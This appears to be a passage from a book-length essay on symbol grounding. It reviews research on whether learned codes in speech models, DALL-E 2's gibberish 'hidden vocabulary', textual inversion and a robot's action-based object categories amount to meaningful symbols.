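*Phonemes* are the sound classes that distinguish the words of a language. English "peak" and "beak" differ in one phoneme. Van den Oord and colleagues tested how closely their codes matched phonemes, using a smaller model with 128 entries and 25 codes a second. They assigned each entry to whichever of 41 phonemes it occurred with most often. This gave the right phoneme 49.3% of the time, against 7.2% for a random code, which can do no better than always guessing the most common phoneme.

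Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders*, reached 64.5% with 32,768 entries. They fixed the assignment on a small labelled set and tested it on other recordings. Their floor was higher, at 16%, the score for answering "silence" every time. As a share of the distance from floor to perfect score, the earlier result is about 45% and this one about 58%. A network with the same encoder design, trained on phoneme labels, scored 80%.

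Those 32,768 entries amount to nearly 800 per phoneme, and most of them added little accuracy, since 256 entries already gave 58.6%. The match is also partly due to the researchers, who chose their settings to get the highest phoneme accuracy. As with InfoGAN's ten categories, their choices reflected what they hoped to find. An early version with 256 entries and the raw waveform as input scored 37.6%. The score rose to 56.2% when they fed the encoder standard speech-recognition features, which discard pitch, and randomly replaced some codes with their neighbours during training, so that a code had to stay useful for longer than an instant.

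The units are mostly smaller than phonemes. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (2023) describes them as "sub-phonemic events" and treats each phoneme as a distribution over units. This distribution is broader for vowels than for consonants. In *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?* (2022), the match between units and phonemes was poor with 20 units and clear with 50, though several difficult phonemes were still spread over more than one unit. Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, also found that units specialised in particular phonemes and that similar sounds tended to share units.

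How closely the codes appear to match phonemes depends on the measure. In *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021) applied four measures to the same codes and found that the best codebook size varied with the measure. Mutual information between codes and phonemes, scaled so that 1 would be a perfect match, never got much above 0.25. Higy and colleagues warn that the units are "not exact analogs" of the ones in linguistic theory.

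A phoneme is also more abstract than a sound. The p in "speak" lacks the puff of air that follows the p in "peak", and on its own it could pass for the b in "beak", but English speakers still class it as a p. In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) trained simple probes on HuBERT's continuous vectors to sort such sounds in two ways, by the puff of air and by phoneme. They added a control group of other sounds that follow an s, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the s.

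Both probes scored close to the maximum. A copy of HuBERT with random weights did worse but still beat chance, so part of the probes' success comes from the vectors having many dimensions. When the vectors were reduced to a few dimensions, the network trained on speech did better than both the random copy and a network trained on other audio. All the recordings came from a single speaker, and Martin and colleagues suspect that this speaker's pronunciation of b may have distorted the comparison between the two groupings. Even so, HuBERT's vectors seem to contain something close to the phoneme as well as the sound.

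### Form and signified

Even if the learned units matched phonemes perfectly, they would lack most of what people mean by meaning. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure divided a linguistic sign into a *signifier*, its form, and a *signified*, the concept that goes with the form. The signifier of "cat" is a sequence of three phonemes, and its signified is roughly the concept of a furry animal with four legs. The phonemes distinguish "cat" from "bat" and "cap", but none of them has a signified of its own.

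The VQ-VAE's codes capture the form of speech rather than its meaning. In another experiment, van den Oord and colleagues trained a second network to continue sequences of codes, then turned its output back into sound. The result contained clear words and parts of sentences, whereas earlier systems that worked directly on waveforms had produced babble. The second network had learned which sounds tend to follow which, but nothing in its training connected the words to what they refer to.

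Even if a code doesn't mean what a word means, it may still be about a sound. Millikan's theory ties content to function, and on that theory a sound is the most likely content, because training kept the codes for helping the decoder rebuild sounds. If the code that usually goes with t turns up for a d, and the decoder produces a t, the result is wrong by the standard that training applied. The case for misrepresentation is somewhat better here than with the digits, because the standard and the supposed content both concern sound, whereas the digit codes were supposedly about sevens but were trained by a standard that concerned pixels. The case is weaker if we say that the code is about the English phoneme p, since the reconstruction error has no term for how English speakers group their sounds.

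Engineers often call such units "semantic tokens", but *Entropy-based Coarse and Compressed Semantic Speech Representation Learning* (2025) notes that they may mainly encode phonetic structure. Much of the evidence comes from *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, in which Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) compared word pairs that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs close in meaning, such as "dog" and "puppy". For each pair, they measured how closely the two words' vectors inside a speech model aligned in direction.

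In every layer of every model, pairs of words that sound alike were closer together than synonyms, though synonyms were closer than random pairs. Synonyms in different languages were also slightly closer than chance, even in a model trained only on English. Choi and colleagues suggest that this could be a limited ability to translate, but words with the same meaning in related languages often sound alike.

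Choi and colleagues also questioned some apparent successes at understanding. Speech models had scored above 99% at classifying spoken commands by what the speaker wants, such as a change of language. But when the researchers gave a simple classifier only a count of each word in a command, it scored 100% on the same test. A system can therefore do well on this test by recognising words, without any information about what they mean.

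### Arithmetic with speech sounds

Two years later, the same first author and a different team studied how speech models arrange sounds. The title of their paper, *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), is the pattern they expected to find. The sounds d and t differ in voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, and so do b and p. If a model represents voicing as a direction, subtracting t's vector from d's should give that direction, and adding it to p's vector should give something close to b's.

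Such an analogy counted as a success if the calculated vector was closer to real examples of b than random other sounds were, but less close than two examples of b are to each other. On English recordings, 94% of the analogies succeeded in the last layer of HuBERT and 92% in the last layer of WavLM, a similar model. The success rate was 61% in the best layer of wav2vec 2.0, an older model that also learns from unlabelled recordings, and at most 19% with ordinary acoustic features. On recordings from 95 other languages, where about two thirds of the analogies involved a sound that English lacks, the rate was 93% for WavLM, although it had trained only on English, and 45% for HuBERT.

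There was an intervention as well. Choi, Yeo and colleagues trained a separate network, a vocoder, to turn WavLM's vectors back into sound. To change one speech sound, they replaced its vectors r with

r + λv

where v is the direction for a feature such as voicing and λ says how far to go. They tried eight features, with λ between −5 and 5. In each case the acoustic measurements moved the way phonetics predicts, and by degrees, with no sudden switch from one sound to another. Adding the lip-rounding direction to the vowel of "see" made a rounded front vowel, which English does not have.

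WavLM does not produce audio, so the researchers added a vocoder to turn its vectors into sound, and they tested only one. The vocoder was trained only to reconstruct recordings and was given no information about voicing or lip-rounding. It still produced the expected changes in sound, which is fairly good evidence that the vectors are organised by such features, though the researchers needed labelled sounds to find the directions that correspond to them.

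In an older and more famous example of vector arithmetic, subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The directions in that example relate to what words mean, whereas those in Choi, Yeo and colleagues' experiments relate to the lips and the vocal folds, so their result concerns the signifier.

### Finding words after removing the phonemes

Speech models contain information about which word someone is saying, but a probe could infer the word from its phonemes, just as a reader can identify "cat" from its letters. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tried to prevent this. They also criticized comparisons of overall similarity, such as "dog" with "puppy", because information about meaning could be present in a few of a vector's dimensions but be obscured by the others when whole vectors are compared.

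HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 both produce one vector for every 20 milliseconds of speech. Huo and Dunbar labelled each vector with its phoneme, estimated the average vector for each phoneme, and subtracted that average from each of the phoneme's vectors. For example, if the vectors for a certain vowel average (2, 1) and one of them in "cat" is (2.5, 0.6), the remainder is (0.5, −0.4). They trained a linear probe to use only the remainder to pick the right word out of 8,217. In stricter versions, they subtracted the averages for sequences of two or three phonemes.

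The subtraction removed most of the phoneme information. In HuBERT's ninth layer, a probe's accuracy at naming the phoneme fell from 86% to 28%; always guessing the most common phoneme would give about 12%. The word probe was much less affected, and its accuracy still peaked in the later layers, the ninth and tenth in HuBERT and the seventh and eighth in wav2vec 2.0. Removing sequences of three phonemes considerably lowered the word probe's accuracy for words of three to six phonemes, but in those layers it stayed well above the accuracy of guessing the most common word that contains the sequence.

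Huo and Dunbar conclude that the models treat words as units, to some extent independently of the local sounds. Training did not obviously require this. HuBERT has to predict hidden stretches of speech at least 200 milliseconds long, about three phonemes, and its targets come from clusters of single frames. A model that tracked only neighbouring sounds could have done part of this task.

They also say that their experiment does not show what the models encode about words, or whether any of it is meaning. A model might gather sounds from a stretch longer than three phonemes, and the probe could then identify a long word from its form alone. Even if the model has a separate representation for the word, that may only let it recognise the word when it recurs. A person listening to an unfamiliar language can learn to notice a recurring word without knowing what it refers to.

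Some evidence does point to meaning. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) reports earlier findings that the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0 encode word meaning best. It also cites work in which speech models' similarity ratings for pairs of spoken sentences correlate with people's, beyond what shared words explain. Huo and Dunbar's point about probes applies to the first finding, because anything that identifies a word can be used to look up its properties, but the second is harder to explain that way. Speech models still do worse than text models on tests of understanding, perhaps partly because they are trained on less language. BERT, an early language model, was trained on more than 3 billion words of text, which would take roughly 400,000 hours to say aloud.

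Another possible remedy is to give the network something besides speech. One of the two models that Higy and colleagues tested learned from photographs with spoken captions, by bringing each caption's vector close to the vector for its picture. They cite earlier work by David Harwath and colleagues on a similar model, in which codebooks in the lower layers corresponded to parts of words and those in the higher layers to whole words. Such a model benefits from linking the word "dog" to pictures of dogs, whatever the word sounds like, and speech recordings alone don't provide that link.

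## Gibberish words that made DALL-E 2 draw birds

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, learned from links between words and pictures. A user types a description, called a prompt, and the system returns matching pictures. Within two months of the announcement, two computer scientists claimed that the system also had a hidden vocabulary, in which "Apoploe vesrreaitais" means birds.

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe how the system works. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for pictures. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images so that a picture's vector would lie close to the vector of its caption. To make a picture x from a caption y, a network called the prior first predicts a suitable CLIP image vector z. A decoder then starts from random noise and removes it step by step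 until a picture matching z remains:

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) P(z | y)

Both steps return something whatever the user types, so the system has no way of rejecting a prompt as nonsense.

DALL-E 2 was also bad at drawing text. When asked for a sign that says "deep learning", it drew signs with garbled lettering. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that CLIP's vectors may not record spelling precisely. The system also receives captions as numbers that stand for words and fragments of words, without their spelling. It can learn to draw a word or fragment only if it appears written out in the training pictures.

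### Typing the drawn text back in

Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used this weakness to find new prompts. They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and entered the gibberish from the resulting picture as prompts. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetable dishes, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. When they repeated the farmers prompt, they found "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs. A picture of two whales talking about food contained something like "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced seafood.

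Daras and Dimakis make two claims. The first is that certain nonsense strings reliably produce pictures of certain things. The second is that the text in the pictures fits the captions, as though the farmers really were discussing vegetables. The birds are no evidence for the second claim, because the farmers' caption did not mention them. Daras and Dimakis suggest that the farmers are talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables, but one could make up a similar story if the string had produced rain or tractors.

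The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) accepted the first claim and rejected the second. He points out that the strings DALL-E 2 draws look somewhat like what the prompt asks for but differ every time. In his view they are random, and a random string can still produce consistent pictures.

### Combinations, styles and failures

Daras and Dimakis also tried the phrases inside longer prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced some pictures of birds eating bugs. This is weaker evidence than it seems that DALL-E 2 combined the meanings of the two phrases, because birds commonly eat bugs, so the bird phrase and "eating" might have been enough to produce those pictures. They could have checked by leaving out the second phrase, or by asking for bugs eating birds. The reversed prompt would still have been hard to interpret, because DALL-E 2 often mixed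 up which property belonged to which object even in plain English prompts, such as one for a red cube on top of a blue one.

When they asked for the bird phrase in different styles, DALL-E 2 changed the style as requested but sometimes drew flying insects instead of birds. Daras's web page for the paper therefore translates the phrase as "something that flies". This is the disjunction problem again, because if the translation widens to cover whatever the phrase produces, the phrase can never produce the wrong thing.

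The other phrases were less reliable. The one for bugs produced bugs or pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. Some of the strings tested gave unrelated pictures, and finding a reliable one took a lot of experimentation.

Benjamin Hilton, a researcher, found in his own tests that adding a word or two to a gibberish phrase could change the subject of the pictures. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, adding "cartoons" to the phrase for bugs gave pictures of grandmothers, and adding "3D render" gave things from the sea. Daras replied that the vocabulary seemed robust in easy prompts but not in hard ones. Ordinary words depend on context too, but "cartoons" ought to change how the bugs look, not replace them. Hilton conceded that the bird phrase gave him birds every time, and that there was "for sure something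 to this".

### Why a nonsense string might give birds

One explanation starts with how the system splits text. *Byte-pair encoding* begins with single letters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. Shoemaker (2024), in *Verkettete Textualität [Concatenative Textuality]*, gives an example in which "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2, "newest" 6 and "widest" 3. The letters e and s occur together 6 + 3 = 9 times, and no pair is more frequent, so the first step joins them into "es". Two more steps turn this into "est" at the end of a word, and another two make "low". "Newest" is then split into n, e, w, est, and "lower" into low, e, r.

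A network can represent a word it has never seen by combining the vectors of word fragments, called *tokens*. Shoemaker ran the bird phrase through a tokenizer for the language model GPT-3 and got A, pop, loe, v, es, r, re, ait, ais. He concludes that the response to such phrases has far more to do with stringing fragments together than with inventing words.

Some fragments may have come from the names of birds. The Conversation notes that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name for the swift family, and Hilton also thought the phrase might look like a Latin species name. But a resemblance in spelling may not carry over to the network, which processes tokens rather than letters. In Shoemaker's split, the shared letters "Apo" fall across two tokens, "A" and "pop". The explanation depends on how DALL-E 2's own tokenizer divided the word, and it may have done so differently.

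Daras and Dimakis offer another explanation, that CLIP's text encoder gives the phrase a vector close to the one for "bird". This was a conjecture, because they could only send prompts to the system and look at the pictures, and they did not measure the distance. It is compatible with the first explanation, because bird-like fragments could be why the vector lies there, though it could also lie there by accident.

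Such an accident would not need to be very precise, because a vector can be some way from that of any real word and still give a recognisable picture. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) mixed the text vectors of 1,000 random pairs of nouns in varying proportions. They had Stable Diffusion, a similar system that uses CLIP's text encoder, make ten pictures from each mixture. When one noun had at least 70% of the weight, an automatic check found it in two or more of the ten pictures for every pair. When the two nouns had equal weight, 62% of pairs gave at least two pictures that combined both, such as a spider with the texture of armour.

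The third explanation is selection. Hilton repeated the whale prompt until he got legible text, which read "Evve waeles". IFLScience's *Text to Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* quotes his view that this was nonsense or a corruption of "whales", and that Daras "got lucky" with a string that produced images of food. If one nonsense string in 100 happened to produce the same kind of image every time, somebody who tried 200 strings would have a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of finding at least one. Selection can explain the discovery of a rare string and its apparent match with the caption, but not why the same string produces birds again when other people try it.

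### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A better test would use several hundred strings, chosen before anyone had seen what they produced. Some would be copied from pictures that DALL-E 2 drew for captions about birds, some from pictures it drew for other captions, and some would be made by randomly shuffling fragments of those strings. Researchers would generate a fixed number of pictures from each string, and people who did not know where the strings came from would say what the pictures showed. The strings from the bird pictures should produce birds more often than the others if the drawn text is a vocabulary, and no more often if Hilton is right.

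The random strings are also needed as a baseline. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) studies pictures that recur across unrelated prompts when a system does not recognise what the user asked for. If many kinds of gibberish produce birds, then birds are a default image rather than a response specific to "Apoploe".

One could test the fragment explanation by building new nonsense words from pieces of the scientific names of bird families, and others from those of fish families. If the explanation is right, the first set should produce pictures of birds and the second pictures of fish. Testing the role of the vectors requires a system whose text encoder researchers can inspect. They would look for strings that contain no bird-like fragments but have vectors close to the one for "bird". If these strings also produce birds, a close vector is enough, and familiar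 fragments are only one way to get such a vector.

### Unreadable strings in language models

More recent work on language models has produced unreadable strings on purpose, which makes them easier to study. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, started from an ordinary sentence S, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. They then replaced one token at a time, looking for the string x from which two models M were most likely to recover the sentence under several instructions t:

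S′ = the x for which Σ log P_M(S | x, t) is largest

A sentence about the share price of a company called GoldMine became a jumble of code, punctuation and scraps of German that included "stock", "Inc." and "20".

Duan and colleagues gave such strings to five models that had not been used in the search and asked them questions in plain English. On facts about invented entities, the models averaged 98% with the original text, 80% with the unreadable version and 54% with the shuffled text the search started from. On simple arithmetic problems, they averaged 88%, 54% and 27%.

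To find out why this worked, Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time and measured how much the model's final vector changed. Deleting tokens left over from the original sentence changed it most. The models seemed to pick out these keywords and reconstruct their order, with help from the question that followed. The researchers acknowledge that their strings inevitably keep some of the original words, and that results were much worse without them. Leftover keywords can't be the whole explanation, though, because the shuffled text also had them and scored lower. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" contains no readable keyword, so the keyword explanation applies to it only if fragments of words can serve as keywords.

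Models do not usually respond consistently to gibberish. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives examples of models' responses to short strings in mixed scripts. The output often identified the text as unreadable and mentioned asking for clarification, but then continued, repeating itself or making up a task. These were extreme cases chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how common the behaviour is. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) studies whether irrelevant prompts can steer a model. Its instructions for writing such prompts warn that the model will fail the task if given pure gibberish with no English around it.

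### Reliable output and borrowed meaning

If the bird phrase always produced birds, a theory that equates meaning with reliable response would count it as a word for birds. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield came close to such a theory, but he included in an expression's meaning both the situation in which a speaker utters it and the response it produces in a hearer. DALL-E 2 drew the phrase in a picture about vegetables, so only the response involves birds.

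The phrase passes the second of the four tests, since putting it into a prompt changes the picture. It does badly on selection, because training adjusted CLIP so that captions containing "bird" would match pictures of birds. A phrase that presumably occurred in no caption could not have helped with that, so its effect is a by-product. The phrase also has no standard of its own for what counts as an error. A butterfly drawn for "bird" conflicts with the captioned pictures that the system learned from, while a butterfly drawn for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" conflicts only with the translation that Daras and Dimakis proposed.

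The case also differs from the digit and speech codes, which arose without labels. People wrote the captions that DALL-E 2 learned from, and a caption is a loose label. Whether the phrase works through fragments of Latin names or through a vector near "bird", its connection to birds comes from words that people had already used for them. The phrase also differs from the signals that artificial agents develop to help them with a shared task.

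### A new word fitted to a few pictures

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduces *textual inversion*, a method for adding a usable new word to an existing text-to-image model. A user supplies three to five pictures of, say, a particular teapot. The method adds a made-up word, S\*, to the model's vocabulary and searches for a vector v that makes "A photo of S\*" produce that teapot.

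The model turns each picture into a code, and the method adds a known amount of noise ε to it, giving z_t, where t is the time step that sets the noise level. The model's network ε_θ estimates the noise from z_t, t and the caption y, which a text encoder c_θ has converted into a vector. Textual inversion chooses

v\* = the v for which the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_θ(y))‖² is smallest

The search changes only v and leaves the rest of the model as it was. It takes 5,000 steps, or about two hours.

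The resulting word reproduced details such as the teapot's colour pattern, which descriptions of up to 30 words failed to convey. It also worked in new sentences, such as ones asking for an oil painting of the object or a photograph of it on a beach, although Gal and colleagues usually picked the best of 16 pictures for their examples. The model had trouble placing two such objects side by side and often got precise shapes wrong. Vectors that stayed close to those of ordinary words were easier to use in new sentences but captured less detail.

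Unlike the bird phrase, S\* has a vector that was fitted to reproduce the teapot, so a picture of a different teapot is an error by the standard used in the fitting. But the user chose the teapot, much as the owners of the drinks machine chose the coin. The search for a vector also starts from that of an ordinary word, such as "cat" for a particular cat, and the new word works in sentences only because the model has already learned the other words from captions.

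*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes the same technique for language models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers fitted a new word so that putting it in the gap in "Give me a … answer" would produce a single sentence. They then asked the model, Google's Gemma, for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which seemed to them to have little to do with short answers. They tested "lack" by putting it into prompts in place of the new word, and they call it a "machine-only synonym", meaning a word that affects the model in the relevant way but makes no sense to people. This is better evidence than the bird phrase because the researchers had decided what the new word should do before they tested the synonym, so "lack" could have failed the test.

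## Object categories a robot forms by acting

Captions written by people connected DALL-E 2's bird phrase to birds. A robot can learn without captions, by pushing things and recording what happens. In *DeepSym*, Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the effects of actions by a simulated robot arm with a gripper, then used the code the network had learned to plan new actions.

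### Predicting the effect of a poke

The simulated table held cubes, balls, rectangular cups, upright cylinders and cylinders lying on their sides, each in ten sizes. The robot could poke an object from the front, the side or the top, and it could release one object on top of another. An overhead camera took a depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance instead of a colour. After each poke, the system recorded the effect as four numbers:

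e = (Δx, Δy, Δd, ΔF)

Δx and Δy are the distances the object moved across the image, Δd is the change in its depth, and ΔF is the change in force at the robot's wrist.

An encoder f turns the depth image o into a code made of units that can only be 0 or 1. A decoder g takes this code and the action a, and predicts the effect. Training lowers the total error over all the recorded interactions:

L = Σ ½ (g(f(o), a) − e)²

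The decoder doesn't have to rebuild the picture, so the code needs to keep only what helps predict effects. Suppose a poke moves balls 40 pixels and cubes 10. If balls and cubes are equally common and share a code, the best prediction for both is 25, which gives an error of ½ × 15² = 112.5 for each object. Separate codes reduce this to zero. If upright cylinders also move 10 pixels, giving them a different code from cubes doesn't reduce the error further, however different the two look in the picture.

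Ahmetoglu and colleagues added units until another one no longer reduced the error significantly. They ended up with two units, and therefore four possible codes. Averaged over ten training runs, 99.9% of balls got one code, 100% of cups got another, and 93% of cylinders on their sides got a third. The fourth code went to 99.9% of cubes and 99.9% of upright cylinders. The researchers describe the category for balls as rollable in all directions, the one for cups as pushable and insertable, the one for cylinders on their sides as rollable in a single direction, and the one for cubes and upright cylinders as pushable.

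For comparison, they trained an autoencoder, also with two units, to reconstruct the depth images. It gave no type of object its own category, and its most common category included 61% of the balls and 87% of the cups. Two units are very few for reconstructing an image, so a larger autoencoder might have separated the shapes. Still, the comparison shows that predicting effects can produce useful categories from a code too small to describe the objects' appearance.

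### Categories that follow effects

The robot's code does not separate a cube from an upright cylinder, because the three pokes affect them alike. Someone sorting the objects by name would have to call this category "cube or upright cylinder", much like the "seven or slanted one" of the digit codes. But the effects of the pokes allow a simpler description, roughly "slides when poked", which fits both objects, so neither is misclassified. These objects also have flat bases, so a list of them can't show whether the code is about the base or the sliding. The training is evidence for the sliding, since that is what the decoder had to predict.

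The categories also depend on what the robot can do. When it could only poke objects, its code did not represent size, even though a large cube and a small one produce very different depth images. Ahmetoglu and colleagues then froze the first encoder and trained a second one on stacking, with pairs of objects as input. The second encoder added one unit, which they interpret as "larger-than". The unit is 1 when the lower object is a cup big enough for the upper object to drop into.

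The unit is also 1 when the upper object is a cup below a certain size. The researchers searched their data for a reason and found that a small cup hardly moves the object it lands on. "Larger-than" is therefore only a partial translation, and English has no convenient word for the rest.

They got a similar result with a sliding-tile puzzle made of handwritten digits, with the 0 as the empty space. The network received a picture of the whole board and had to predict how a move would change the pixels. In 41.5% of cases, its code recorded only where the empty space was. When the researchers supplied a picture of a target arrangement one to four moves away, the system's plans moved the empty space to the right position about 90% of the time, but usually did not account for the tiles that were not near it. A distant 7 has no effect on the next move, so the network can predict that move's result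 without the category "seven" that people find on the digit map.

### From categories to plans

Ahmetoglu and colleagues converted the stacking decoder into rules that could be used for planning. Each of the two objects has one of four codes, and the unit for the pair has two values, so the decoder can make only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 different predictions. They trained a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no tests on the codes, to reproduce these predictions. The tree had 24 end points and gave the right prediction 94.8% of the time.

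Each path through the tree is a rule. In English, one rule is that if the upper object rolls in all directions and the lower one is pushable, insertable and not larger, the upper object will rest on top with a probability of 0.959. The researchers translated the rules into a standard planning language so that ready-made software could search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

The system had to build towers of a given height from a given number of objects. On 20 random problems, it produced a workable plan 95% of the time and built the tower 70% of the time. A version that learned a continuous code and sorted it into four clusters afterwards had a planning rate of 25% and a building rate of 15%, mainly because it often misclassified cups. For each version, the researchers used the best of ten trained models.

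The robot also performed 25 trials for each of four heights, always with four objects. It succeeded in 88% of trials when the objects had to stand one on top of another, but in only 32% when they all had to fit inside each other, where the planner had estimated 68%. Eight of the 25 nesting trials failed because of a bad plan, and only eight of the 17 with a correct plan succeeded, so the rules overestimated the chance of successful nesting.

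Most of the bad plans came from a wrong code for a pair of objects, so errors in the code affect what the robot does and can spoil a tower. An earlier version of the paper by Ahmetoglu and colleagues shows a ball that the encoder had put in the same category as cups. The rules would then predict that a small enough object dropped on the ball will go inside it. When the object rolls off instead, the prediction is false, regardless of what anyone calls the ball. This is a better case of misrepresentation than the digit autoencoder, because the standard of error and the supposed content both concern what objects do.

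### Symbols taken from a video model

Two preprints from 2026 also obtain discrete symbols without predefined categories, but neither trains the symbols to predict the effects of actions. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) starts with V-JEPA 2, a network trained on over a million hours of internet video. The network learns by predicting its own internal vectors for hidden parts of a video, not the missing pixels. Liu froze it and fitted a codebook of eight entries to its vectors, as in a VQ-VAE. Five of the entries were used.

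Liu then compared videos of human actions chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or movement timing. Symbol frequencies differed significantly in each comparison, but the mutual information between symbol and action was only 0.036 to 0.117 bits. Telling two equally common actions apart takes 1 bit, so one symbol removes at most about 12% of the uncertainty. Liu suggests that the network represents the physical structure that different actions share and treats their differences as matters of degree. The figures could also mean that eight entries are too few to capture the differences.

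People chose the size of the codebook and the actions to compare, though they gave the codebook no labels. A larger difficulty for the claim that the symbols have original meaning is that V-JEPA 2 does not use them. They summarise its vectors for a researcher, and Liu says a symbol such as number 5 has "no intrinsic meaning".

### Symbols first, labels afterwards

The agent in Fang (2026), in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, moves around a simulated grid or desktop and gets names for objects only after its symbols are in place. A frozen encoder and a small trained network turn each view into a vector z of 32 numbers. The symbol is

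s = the k for which (Wz)_k is largest

where W is a table of 64 rows of random numbers that training never changes. A scripted teacher, which has direct access to the type of object at the agent's position, supplies a label such as "red cube". The system counts how often each label occurs with each symbol. If symbol 17 has occurred nine times with "red cube" and twice with "blue ball", the system answers "red cube" for symbol 17.

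This gave the right label in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the set-up. Another procedure splits a symbol when different objects share it. In a test with 36 objects, accuracy was 97.2% with this procedure and 22.2% without it.

Fang kept the labels away from the symbols because of an earlier experiment in which corrections based on labels could change the symbols. In that experiment, the standard version of the method usually ended up using only about two of its 64 symbols. Variants that kept more symbols in use gave the correct label to fewer than 10% of objects. Fang concludes that no amount of tuning could solve this, which is a strong claim to base on six settings of one method in a small simulated world.

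Fang writes that symbol 17 "has acquired the meaning" of "red cube", but the label's meaning comes from the teacher's script. The symbol already grouped certain views together before it was labeled. The random table W set the boundaries of that group, so training did not select them for any purpose, although it did shape the vectors that the table divides. In one variant, words had an influence even before the labeling, because the encoder was CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures.

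### The zero semantic commitment condition

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi require a system to develop the meanings of its symbols from scratch. Nobody may build meanings into it beforehand or supply them later. The system may have sensors, motors and learning procedures, provided that these are not themselves meaningful. They call this requirement the *zero semantical commitment condition*, and they conclude that all eight proposals they review, including Harnad's, fail it.

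Their objection to Harnad also covers unsupervised networks. They argue that such a network needs built-in biases to find the desired structure, and that a person must then check whether that structure makes sense. The second point is weak, because Ahmetoglu and colleagues changed nothing in the network when they looked at its four categories and called one of them "rollable". The first is stronger, as the theorem of Locatello and colleagues suggests, because without suitable biases the data do not determine what each variable stands for. But a bias need not be a meaning, since a limit of two units, for example, is not about anything.

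People chose the robot's three pokes, its stacking action and the objects. They also wrote the procedure that finds an object in the image and cuts out the area around it. The condition seems to allow these choices, as it allows sensors and motors. It is less clear whether it allows people to choose which effects to record. The researchers recorded movement, depth and force, which made rolling relevant and colour irrelevant, but they did not specify which objects roll.

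The goals fail the condition. The robot had never built a tower of several objects, so Ahmetoglu and colleagues added symbols by hand for the tower's height and the number of objects in it, along with special actions that keep count. In the robot's plans, "height three" has the meaning the researchers gave it. The object categories therefore come much closer to meeting the condition than the plans that use them.

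### Meanings from actions

Taddeo and Floridi (2007), in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, propose a design that they think does meet the condition. In their *action-based semantics*, a symbol's first meaning is an internal state that the agent's own action produces.

The agent consists of two machines. The first acts in the world, and each kind of action e puts it into a state S = f(e). A robot that turns left by 15 or 30 degrees may enter the same state both times, because its hardware does not register the difference. The second machine receives only this state, in a coarser form. If the state is new, the machine takes an unused symbol from a store and records the pair. If it has met the state before, it uses the same symbol again:

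symbol = g(f(e))

If the second machine can't distinguish the states for turning left and turning right, it will use one symbol for both, which an observer might translate as "turning". The symbol is arbitrary, and the pairing happens inside one agent before it communicates with any other. Taddeo and Floridi contrast this with Wittgenstein's account, in which "slab" gets its meaning from what a builder and his assistant do with the word.

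They insist that a symbol's meaning comes from the action the agent performs and not from its goal, because a goal might bring in meaning from outside. Even a random or mistaken action gives its symbol a meaning, which makes it hard to see how the symbol could be wrong. If the robot is supposed to turn left but turns right, the resulting symbol correctly names a right turn. The symbol could be wrong only if the second machine departed from its usual pairing. In DeepSym, by contrast, a code leads to a prediction about an object, and the object may not behave as predicted.

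The agent must also learn to keep its pairings stable. Taddeo and Floridi suggest that pairings could grow stronger with use, in a population whose environment gives more energy to agents that learn this way. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no system, including their own, can meet their condition. He accepts that symbols might develop over the history of a species, but notes that this would give each individual innate resources, which the condition seems to rule out. If he is right, human beings would fail the condition too, and we could infer little from a robot's failure about whether its symbols have original meaning.

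### Whether a symbol needs a body

Harnad holds that symbols need a sensorimotor connection to the things they stand for, and all eight proposals in Taddeo and Floridi's review rely on one. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They hold that a state is about a thing if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected the state for doing so. A system does not need a body for this, because text written by people who live in the world carries information about the world. A body is also not sufficient, because attaching a language model to a robot merely to translate instructions into commands for the arm does not make the model's states about anything new.

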